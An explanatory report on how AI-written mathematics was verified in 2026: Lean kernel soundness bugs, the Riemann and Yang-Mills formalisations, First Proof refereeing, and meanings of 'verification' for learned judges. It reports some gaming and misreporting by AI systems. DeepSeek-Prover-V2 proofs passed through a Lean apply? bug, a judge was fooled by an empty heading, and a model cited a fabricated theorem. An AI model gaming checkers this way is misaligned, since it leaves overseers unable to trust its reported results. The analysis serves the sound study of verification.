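According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" made with the help of AI. It passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

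The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, which de Moura explains in passages that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types in terms of existing ones. For some of these definitions, the kernel builds a simpler helper type and checks that. Any details the helper type didn't use were dropped before the kernel had checked them, so a malformed expression there could go undetected. Nanoda did check those details, but the version that accepted the disproof failed to check a type's name elsewhere. The malformed expression in the disproof was built to pass this version of nanoda.

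On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The Lean team fixed it within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week earlier, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Lean4Lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Using several checkers is much less useful if they share code, just as using several judges is if they make the same mistakes.

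Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the program that translates Lean's shorthand catches the malformed expression. An attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the attack worked even with `comparator`, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for proofs that may be malicious.

Was it a coincidence that one proof exploited two bugs discovered at about the same time? Kumar thinks so but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests instead that models have recently become good enough to find such bugs. The other repairs that summer support this explanation:

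| Repair released | Who found the bug | Cause | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Missing check in the kernel | `comparator` not affected |
| 28 July 2026 | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Kernel dropped details before checking them | `comparator` affected, current nanoda not |
| 14 September 2026 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Kernel's answers depended on what it had compared before | Nanoda rejects the known exploits |
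| 14 September 2026 | Selsam, with the same models | Kernel skipped a check when it couldn't fully work out a type | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 14 September 2026 | Selsam, with the same models | A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | Kernels that don't use the runtime not affected |

(The first repair is in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and the last three are in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).)

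Each of the five bugs could make Lean accept a proof of `False`, and each required a deliberately constructed input. The bug that nanoda shared is the most worrying for people who rely on a second checker, although Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean didn't have it. They have since added further defences. For example, the kernel now also checks the computation rules it generates.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In early 2026, people working with AI found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

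### Bugs around the kernel

Lean can also wrongly report success when its kernel works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, meaningless "proof" of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks next to it. The security firm found the bug behind it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was in a function that extracts pieces of a text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. According to Lean's release notes, the code that ran for this function didn't match the function's definition in Lean. Such a mismatch is dangerous when a proof relies on the output of compiled code. Lean records this reliance as an extra axiom, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks forbid or restrict it.

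An older bug, in Lean versions before 4.20.0, affected published results. A search command called `apply?` could report success although no finished theorem had gone through the kernel's normal check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning. They take it as a warning that such models will exploit any loophole that earns a reward. The proofs show that a false success can get into reported scores without a human attacker, though three cases don't show that training taught the model to exploit the bug.

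### Bugs in a proved compression library

The AI-written Lean version of zlib comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it with a Claude agent. Claude received the code with the theorems and documentation removed, so that it wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. It then ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours and wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in other versions of zlib.

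One bug it found was in the library's code for opening ZIP archives. A 156-byte file can declare an enormous data size. The library used the declared size without checking it, tried to allocate more memory than the computer had, and crashed. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the declared size with the actual size of the file. Nobody had written a specification for this code, so there was nothing to verify it against.

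The other bug was the memory error in Lean's runtime mentioned earlier. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved a tiny block instead. The program could then write far beyond the end of that block. This bug was more serious because it affected every version of Lean released until then, and so other programs that used the runtime.

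Claude found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. The blog post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. In that study, random testing found bugs in the parts that the proof didn't cover, but none in the optimisations that it did.

The zlib result is weaker evidence for the value of the proof than it seems. The main theorem covers only compressed data that the library itself produced, while much of the test consisted of malformed files from elsewhere. The theorem also doesn't cover memory errors. Lean prevents many of these in any program written in it, even one with no proofs. The test supports using Lean for such software, but it can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the language.

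### How these failures differ from a judge's errors

When a formal check goes wrong, people can usually find the exact fault. Kumar's disproof exposed one missing check in the kernel, and the crash on ZIP files exposed one missing comparison. Once the Lean team repairs the kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs to see which ones fail, and can confirm the result with a different checker. A learned judge's mistake is harder to trace because no single line of code causes it. Retraining can make the mistake less frequent, but a new search can still find inputs that fool the retrained judge.

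Until it is fixed, a kernel bug can do more damage than a flaw in a learned judge. Someone who can exploit the bug can prove every statement and its opposite, whereas a judge that wrongly accepts one proof may still reject the next. The average error rate is therefore a poor way to compare the two. The faulty kernels of summer 2026 probably accepted no false theorems from mathematicians who used Lean normally, but they would have accepted any statement from an attacker who knew the bug.

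Wrong statements are more like a judge's errors, because each new translation can introduce a mistake and no single fix removes the risk. They are still easier to correct than a judge's errors. In the candy problem, a reader can identify the missing condition, add it, and have Lean check the proof again.

But a repair helps only the people who adopt it. The Collatz disproof passed nanoda because the copy used was out of date. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined seven versions of miniF2F, a popular benchmark of competition problems, and found between 0 and 13 proven faults in each. Researchers often don't state in their papers which version they used.

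## How AI-written mathematics was checked in 2026

A headline that AI has "solved" a mathematical problem can mean that the proof is correct, that it proves what people meant by the problem, or that people understand why the result is true. Mathematicians used different methods to check each of these in 2026, and several famous results passed one check well before another.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

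The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper setting out the argument. Mint (2026) quotes Alpöge as presenting the proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

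The statement was the easy part to check, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project behind it. In ordinary notation, the definition is

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

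The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean assigns it one, as it does with 2/0. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. The library contains proofs that this function equals the usual sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, these two facts determine its value at every point except 1. People wrote all of this before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make a proof easier.

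Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the remaining checks. The table combines the accounts of this log in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Check | Result by 22 November | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | All 175,187 succeeded | Broken proofs |
| Compare the five main theorems with the intended statements | All matched | A changed or weakened statement |
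| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones | Gaps and hidden assumptions |
| Run the checker nanoda | Accepted in about 28 minutes | A bug in the official kernel |
| Run the checker con-leche | Accepted in about 3 minutes | A bug in the official kernel |
| Run the checker Lean4Lean | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps | A bug in the official kernel |
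| Run the official kernel on the complete exported proof | Still running | Code that adds theorems without a check |

Four months earlier, the official kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so agreement among several kernels was valuable evidence. According to Mint, the communities also used con-ron, which, like con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own soundness. The checkers worked on an exported file that holds the proof but cannot run any code hidden in the original Lean files.

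On 21 November, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The two organisations that lead work on Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that nanoda accepted 1,484,729 individual definitions and theorems in that check.

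The certificate also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not all the wider families that mathematicians study. Nor is it enough to settle the million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

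### Making the proof readable

Few people could learn anything from the original code. Alpöge said it contained a lot of obvious junk but still compiled, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that it keeps the five main theorems and also passed independent checks. Formal checking makes such editing safe because anyone can rerun the checkers to see whether a cut has broken the argument.

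Rubinstein then explained the core of the proof in 15 steps. Other people produced two full accounts in ordinary mathematical language, 1,687 and 1,155 pages long. AI did much of the work on both, and at the start of December people had not completed an independent review of either. The Lean proof doesn't show that these accounts are correct, because an account of a correct proof can still describe it wrongly.

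This happened with another famous result of 2026, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of flowing fluids. OpenAI released the solution on 8 September as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean hasn't checked the one that people read in the paper.

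Understanding the proof also matters for what mathematicians can do next. James Maynard pointed out that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that somebody still has to pick out the essential ideas from the huge formalisation. Extensions are already appearing, including one that the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November for the zeta functions of certain other number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, but the code relies on three extra axioms meant to state theorems from the literature. Until somebody confirms that they do so accurately, this result is less secure than the original.

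### Five physicists and the Yang–Mills proof

For OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, people had to do more of the work of checking the statement. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four known forces. The Millennium Prize problem asks for a rigorous construction of the theory and a proof that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had proved the first part. The company gave the material to five outside physicists, David Gross, Jaffe, Douglas, Klebanov and Nekrasov, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied.

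Lean established that the proof was correct. The committee compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and judged that the formal theorem matched it, but had not worked through the whole argument. The model had also written a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee did "not claim to fully understand" this version. The committee also said that the earlier human work behind the proof, which includes techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, had not received proper credit.

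The mathematician Peter Woit disputes their judgement about the statement. The official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, rules out "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other methods establish properties of the result. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit, but may reveal little about that limit. Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved this kind of existence, and that calling it half of the prize problem is misleading.

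No proof checker can resolve this disagreement, since both sides can accept that the theorem is true. The disagreement is about which properties of the limit the theorem includes and whether those are enough to meet the official description. The committee is in a good position to judge, because Jaffe helped write that description. But OpenAI chose the committee, and at first outsiders couldn't examine the material. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing anything, but a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), also by Woit.

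The committee published the Lean code in November and, after more criticism, the 1,147 pages. Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments published with them mostly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and that the assessments of OpenAI's two more ambitious results, on theories that include matter particles, are very incomplete. Within hours of the code's publication, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into written explanations.

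Checking statements one at a time is slow. The website Left to Solve invites people to use AI agents on 45,232 open problems, and media reports in December credited it with 2,616 solutions. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) objects that thousands of the submissions accepted by machine still need a human decision, and that many answer the wrong question. It is a sceptical personal blog and gives no figure for these, so it is weak evidence about the rate. The same problem occurs in benchmarks, where wrong formal statements are common.

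### Errors that reached the referees of First Proof

Most AI-written proofs have no formal version, so people have to find the mistakes. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. In the first round, in February 2026, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also entered proofs by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes going back and forth with ChatGPT to verify and edit these proofs, and using human judgement to choose the best attempt at some problems. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six.

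*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second round, four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, and two or three expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system wrote it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and saw no need to check the repair.

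Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. On the first four problems, 7 of the 16 solutions passed, and at least two of the other nine were presented as incomplete. Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and can have it check its own work. These checks still let through serious errors. The UCLA harness based its answer to the third problem on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. On the fourth, it proved a weaker theorem than the one requested, which is the ordinary-language equivalent of formalizing the wrong statement. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used without a harness, cited a real paper for a "Quoted Theorem" that does not appear in it and was essentially the problem itself.

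Referees also noticed that the solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest ones. They flagged missing or wrong citations in 23 of the 39 solutions. Several solutions to one problem closely followed a published paper without crediting its argument. This doesn't make a proof wrong, but it would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

For its third round in October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. The numbers of correct solutions come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

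| System | Main models | Submitted | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In total, 22 of the 45 solutions that reached the referees were not correct. Some of these may have been openly partial answers, which scored zero instead of a negative number. Each solution had at least two referees, so these 22 took at least 44 expert readings. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the negative scores count this burden in the evaluation, and warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

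A harness can reduce errors, but doesn't always. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at a cost of $1,888 instead of $36. MerLean used the same model and solved three fewer. With only ten problems, chance could explain much of these differences. False acceptance rates also can't be calculated from these counts without knowing how many wrong drafts each harness discarded. Siege avoided some errors by declining half of the problems, though at least one other system solved each of them.

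Learned judges can also find errors that earlier reviews missed. OSVerify, a checker built on language models, examined eleven preprints from OpenAI and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and that experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer, the OpenAI coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it.

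All the models that drafted and reviewed this proof came from OpenAI, and judges tend to miss errors that resemble their own. That may not be the whole explanation, because OSVerify used an OpenAI model to find an error in at least one other paper. These cases show that a clean report from several model reviewers is weak evidence that a research proof is correct. They don't show how often OSVerify misses errors.

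### What authors should publish

Many mathematicians have endorsed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which sets out what authors should do when they publish AI-assisted results. It asks them to disclose their use of language models, look for earlier work that the model failed to cite, and supply a formalisation where that is feasible and appropriate.

A search for earlier work can show that a supposedly new result is already known. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems by Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had instead found existing papers unknown to the mathematician who maintains the list of problems. A formal proof of each result would not have revealed that it was already published.

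Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, goes further than the declaration, arguing that anyone who reports a result obtained with a language model has a responsibility to provide a formalisation. Model-written proofs often contain subtle mistakes, and a formalised proof is more likely to be correct and easier to check than a long, unfamiliar argument. Boldt acknowledges that a formal statement can fail to match the written one and that models have found bugs in proof checkers that let false proofs through. Boldt does not require the code to follow Mathlib's conventions, which would let other people reuse it but takes specialised knowledge.

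Boldt defends setting requirements for authors who use AI that other mathematicians don't face, because these authors do much less of the work themselves and because referees need protection from large numbers of quickly produced papers. The First Proof results support the second point, since about half of the third-round submissions were not correct. The effort needed to comply is harder to judge. OpenAI finished formalising its Yang–Mills proof about five weeks after its model had written the original, but a small university group doesn't have a leading lab's resources. The Leiden Declaration's exception for cases where formalisation isn't feasible therefore seems sensible, at least for now.

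Boldt also wants authors to publish their prompts, the exact model version and any harness, so that others can learn from the method and repeat the experiment. OpenAI published the full two-page prompt behind its July proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, but not the model version. This information is useful for studying AI, but it is not further evidence that a formally checked proof is correct.

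Boldt's last demand is an explanation written by a human author who completely understands the argument. The Riemann proof did not meet this standard when Alpöge released it. A strict version of the rule would have required Alpöge to withhold a correct proof that others were able to check in a day and begin explaining within a week. Asking for the explanation before journal publication, instead of before any release, would avoid this problem.

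Papers that use AI for only a few steps can follow simpler rules. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) names the seven lemmas and propositions that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to prove, and states that the authors carefully reviewed each one before including it. In 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried labelling every paragraph of a paper as written by a human or by AI, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that this takes a lot of time and that the boundary is often unclear, for instance when a person corrects a model's text. Listing the AI-assisted results takes much less work and still lets a referee see which arguments to read most carefully.

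## What "verification" means in standards, computer science and machine learning

In 2026 people called the Riemann proof "verified" when Lean's checkers accepted it. OSVerify also has the word in its name, although it relies on language models to look for mistakes in papers. Both uses have precedents. Engineers, computer scientists and machine-learning researchers had their own meanings for "verification" before these systems existed, and a learned judge fits some of those meanings but not others.

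### Objective evidence

Much of engineering shares one definition. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The sentence comes from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, an international vocabulary of quality management. IUPAC's *verification* repeats it for chemists, and ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) put it first among four senses in their vocabulary of software and systems engineering. (ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced the 2015 edition and modified some definitions, but these other vocabularies use the 2015 wording.)

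The evidence can come from an inspection, alternative calculations or a review of documents, according to a note in Electropedia, so it doesn't have to be a proof. *Objective evidence*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), quotes ISO's definition of the term, "data supporting the existence or verity of something". People can obtain such data by observation, measurement, test "or by other means". None of these definitions sets a minimum amount, so a few test runs of a sorting program can count as evidence.

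Some fields are stricter. CAA's *GM 21.B.225(a) Objective evidence*, guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, requires evidence to be a fact that somebody has documented or could document, based on "observations, measurements or tests that can be verified", though it lists interviews among the usual sources. JCGM's *verification*, from the international vocabulary of measurement science, is worded almost like ISO's definition but adds that measurement uncertainty should be considered where it applies. For example, if a rod may be at most 100.0 mm long, a reading of 99.9 mm doesn't prove that it complies when the instrument can be off by 0.2 mm.

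Other definitions are looser. *Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, collects several. The one from project management calls verification an evaluation of "whether or not" a product complies with a requirement or other condition, and doesn't mention evidence.

The standards separate verification from *validation*, which means checking whether a product suits its intended use. According to a note in the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, a system can meet its stated requirements and still be unsuitable for its users. The empty-list program is an extreme case. A proof that its output is always in order verifies the program against a bad requirement, which validation should catch. The vocabulary isn't fully consistent about this distinction, because one of its five senses of "validation" is evaluating whether a system satisfies specified requirements.

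An earlier edition of the same vocabulary listed "formal proof of program correctness" as a separate sense of verification. The 2017 edition doesn't, so a formal proof is now one of several ways to provide objective evidence. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification, also groups formal methods with simulation and evaluation as ways to analyse AI systems. iTeh Standards' *Software and systems engineering* summarises a standard on verification tools that covers proof tools and model checkers but excludes testing tools, possibly only because testing tools have their own standard.

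### Proof against every input

Programming researchers often mean something much narrower. The lecture *Verification and LLMs* requires a program verifier to be sound, and defines one as a tool that proves theorems about what a program will do without running it. This definition includes the type checkers in ordinary programming languages but excludes tests, which incorrect programs can pass. For example, a program that always returned the same eleven numbers passed the textbook's sorting test. A systems engineer can therefore call a tested program verified while a specialist in program analysis disagrees, even when no language model is involved.

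Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, also has a strict definition. A verifier *V* is a fixed procedure that receives a claim *x* and a *certificate* *c*, a piece of supporting information, and then accepts or rejects:

- If *x* is true, *V* accepts it with at least one certificate.
- If *x* is false, *V* rejects it with every certificate.

For the claim "8,633 is not prime", the number 89 is a certificate, because *V* can check that 89 divides 8,633 with no remainder. For the false claim "8,641 is not prime", no certificate works. *V* must also finish in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the claim, so it can't replace a missing certificate with an enormous search.

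A proof checker has the same structure, with the theorem as the claim and the proof as the certificate. Some theorems have only very long proofs, so checking them can exceed the time limit, but the guarantee against false claims is the same.

A weaker version lets *V* toss coins. It must then satisfy

for every false *x* and every *c*: P(*V* accepts) ≤ 1/3.

The probability of error depends only on *V*'s own coin tosses, and independent repetitions can make it arbitrarily small. Freivalds's check of matrix multiplication is an example, with an error bound of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Interactive proofs extend the idea by letting *V* exchange messages with a prover.

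A learned judge's false acceptance rate looks similar but is an average:

average of P(the judge accepts) over the wrong answers that testers sampled ≤ ε.

This limit allows the judge to accept one particular wrong answer every time, as long as that answer is rare in the sample. The complexity-theory limit rules this out, so searching for a weak spot doesn't help a person get a wrong answer accepted.

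### How trained scorers became "verifiers"

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the key. A second model, the "verifier", learned to predict these marks. On new problems, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

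Cobbe and colleagues argued that verification is generally simpler than generation, a familiar idea in complexity theory. But their verifier was not guaranteed to reject false claims. Some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning and still got a "correct" label. Results got worse with more than about 400 candidates per problem, which the researchers attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Shen and colleagues trained a similar scorer in the same year and called it a "ranker", a more exact name for a model that picks the best of several candidates.

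The phrase "verifiable rewards" spread after Lambert and colleagues used it in *Tülu 3* (2024), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a model with rewards from a program instead of a learned reward model. The program compared mathematical answers with a key or checked whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as one about its length. Machine learning therefore used "verifiable" for tasks that could be checked without a trained model, even though it also used "verifier" for a kind of trained model.

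The ISO/IEC/IEEE software vocabulary uses "verifiable" more broadly, for anything that "can be checked for correctness by a person or tool". An essay question with a marking scheme could count as verifiable in this sense.

Machine-learning usage has since become looser as well. The title of Cai and colleagues' paper on checking errors includes "verifiable yet noisy rewards" and "imperfect verifiers", and the title of Plesner and colleagues' paper includes "imperfect verifier". In machine learning, a verifier is usually whatever produces the verdict, however accurate it is, whereas in program analysis a verifier by definition does not accept wrong programs. Kwok and colleagues, who distinguish verifiers from judges, are a partial exception to the machine-learning usage.

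### A learned judge under each definition

| Usage | What it requires | Does a learned judge's acceptance qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A score or verdict on an output | Yes |
| Project management | An evaluation against a condition | Yes, if somebody stated the condition |
| ISO 9000 (2015) | Objective evidence that specified requirements are met | Sometimes |
| UK aviation guidance | A documentable fact based on checkable observations or tests | Only if others can check the findings |
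| Metrology | Objective evidence, with uncertainty considered | Only with relevant error rates |
| Program analysis | A sound proof about a program | No |
| Complexity theory | A limit on false acceptance for every input | No, unless somebody establishes such a limit |

The hard cases are in the middle of the table. Under the ISO definition, somebody must have specified the requirement. Another definition in the software vocabulary refers to conditions "imposed at the start" of a development phase, which rules out criteria that a judge invents while reading. A judge can meet this condition if its rubric was written in advance, but a judge asked only whether an answer is good has no specified requirement to confirm.

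The verdict must also be evidence. A recorded "YES" is data, but it supports the claim that an answer is correct only if the judge says "YES" more often to correct answers than to wrong ones. How much more often the same judge does so depends on the task and on the model that wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of Qwen3-32B's wrong mathematical answers but only about a third of those from a weak Llama model. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku's acceptance of an answer was not a useful indication that the answer was correct.

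The strongest argument for counting a judge's output as objective evidence is that the standards accept document review, which usually means that a person reads the documents and forms a view. It would be inconsistent to exclude a model's output just because it is also a judgement. But a good human review produces findings that others can check, such as a missing signature on page 12. A judge that names the violated requirement and the faulty line provides something similar. A bare score of 15 out of 20 gives others no such finding to check. Anyone with the same model can reproduce the score, but that doesn't show that it is right.

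Metrology distinguishes between verifying an instrument and verifying the thing it measures. JCGM give the performance of a measuring system as one example of what people can verify. By analogy, a judge's clean test record verifies a claim about the judge, because it is objective evidence about the judge's false acceptance rate on answers like those tested. It does not verify the next answer the judge accepts.

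Learned judges fit the strict definitions less well. In complexity theory, reliably accepting a single false claim is enough to disqualify a judge as a verifier of true claims, and researchers have found many such failures. One judge gave high scores to a stock heading with no solution under it. Technically, any fixed procedure that meets the time limit is a verifier for the set of claims it can accept with some certificate. For a learned judge, this set includes every false claim for which somebody can find an argument the judge accepts, so it isn't the set of true claims.

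A trained judge can still qualify as a verifier if the possible inputs are few enough for people to test them all. Arunkumar and colleagues studied access rules with 124,416 possible cases, which a judge taking one second per case could work through in about 35 hours. If it always gave the same verdict on the same case, the testers would then know every error it makes. There are far too many possible essays, programs or proofs to test a judge this way.

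People could also formally analyse the judge itself. In a standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) distinguish demonstrating robustness, which is possible with statistics, from proving it, which requires formal analysis. Robustness here means that a network keeps performing well when conditions vary, and a proof of it wouldn't show that a judge is right. Proving that a judge never accepts a wrong output would require a precise definition of "wrong", and with that definition people could often check the output formally without the judge.

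A learned judge's rejection sometimes meets the strict standard. When GPT-5.5 judged a set of clinical rules unsafe, it gave an example of a violation, and running the rules on that example confirmed it. In complexity-theory terms, GPT-5.5 supplied the certificate, and the program that ran the rules was the verifier.

### Verification Autonomy Levels

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a scale that grades all these kinds of checking by where their standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees.

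| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | An independent source, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can decide | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within that domain |
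| L5 | Any property whatsoever | Impossible to achieve |

"Nothing is missing" refers to the answer, and Yin calls this completeness. (A complete checker, by contrast, never rejects a correct output.) In one of Yin's experiments, a model had to find every value of *a* that gave a function a maximum of 3. It answered 2, but the right answer was 0 and 2. The answer passed the L2 check because 2 worked when substituted into the problem, but it failed an L3 check that compared it with the full set of solutions.

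This is the same problem as the weak specification of sorting. The first check tested only whether every listed value was a solution. The second also tested whether every solution was on the list, so moving up a level here meant writing a stronger specification.

The scale also distinguishes proving a formal statement from showing that the original answer is correct. If a language model translates a problem into Lean and the kernel accepts a proof, Yin assigns L4 to the claim that the theorem holds and L0 to the claim that the original answer is correct. The L0 rating is consistent with documented cases of unfaithful translation, though a person can provide some assurance that the answer is correct by comparing the Lean statement with the original problem.

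Yin's most disputable rule is that an L2 source must be independent, meaning that its errors aren't correlated with those of the system it checks. Yin calls an answer from another language model "external but not independent" and puts it at L0, no higher than a model's assessment of its own work.

Good evidence supports part of this. Judges tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own reasoning, and leading models from different companies make many of the same errors. But Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading and open-weight models, and Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances varied widely with the model it was checking. Judges can therefore be more or less independent of the models they check, and a judge that shares some of a model's errors can still provide evidence.

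Other kinds of checkers can share errors too. Lean4Lean shared a bug with Lean's official kernel, and Gemini and one human reviewer both gave full marks to the same wrong translation. It makes sense to assume that any two checkers share errors, whether or not they are language models, until someone has measured how often they fail together. A good measurement should be able to change the grade.

Yin also applies the rule inconsistently. Yin puts DiVERSE, a trained model that scores steps of reasoning, at L2 because its training labels came from known answers. Yin puts Factcheck-GPT at L0/L1 because the known answers in its benchmark don't support the verdicts it gives in use. The same is true of DiVERSE, which has no answer key when it scores a new solution. Yin's list of limitations also puts reward models at L0 or L1, although many of them learn from known answers in much the same way as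 DiVERSE.

NeMo Guardrails, a set of checks from the chipmaker NVIDIA, raises a related problem. Its developers and users write the conditions, and a language model applies them. Yin maintains that the level depends on the source of the standard, not on the judge, yet assigns these checks to L0 because a model makes the decision. Grading the source and the judge separately could distinguish a human-written rubric from criteria that a model made up.

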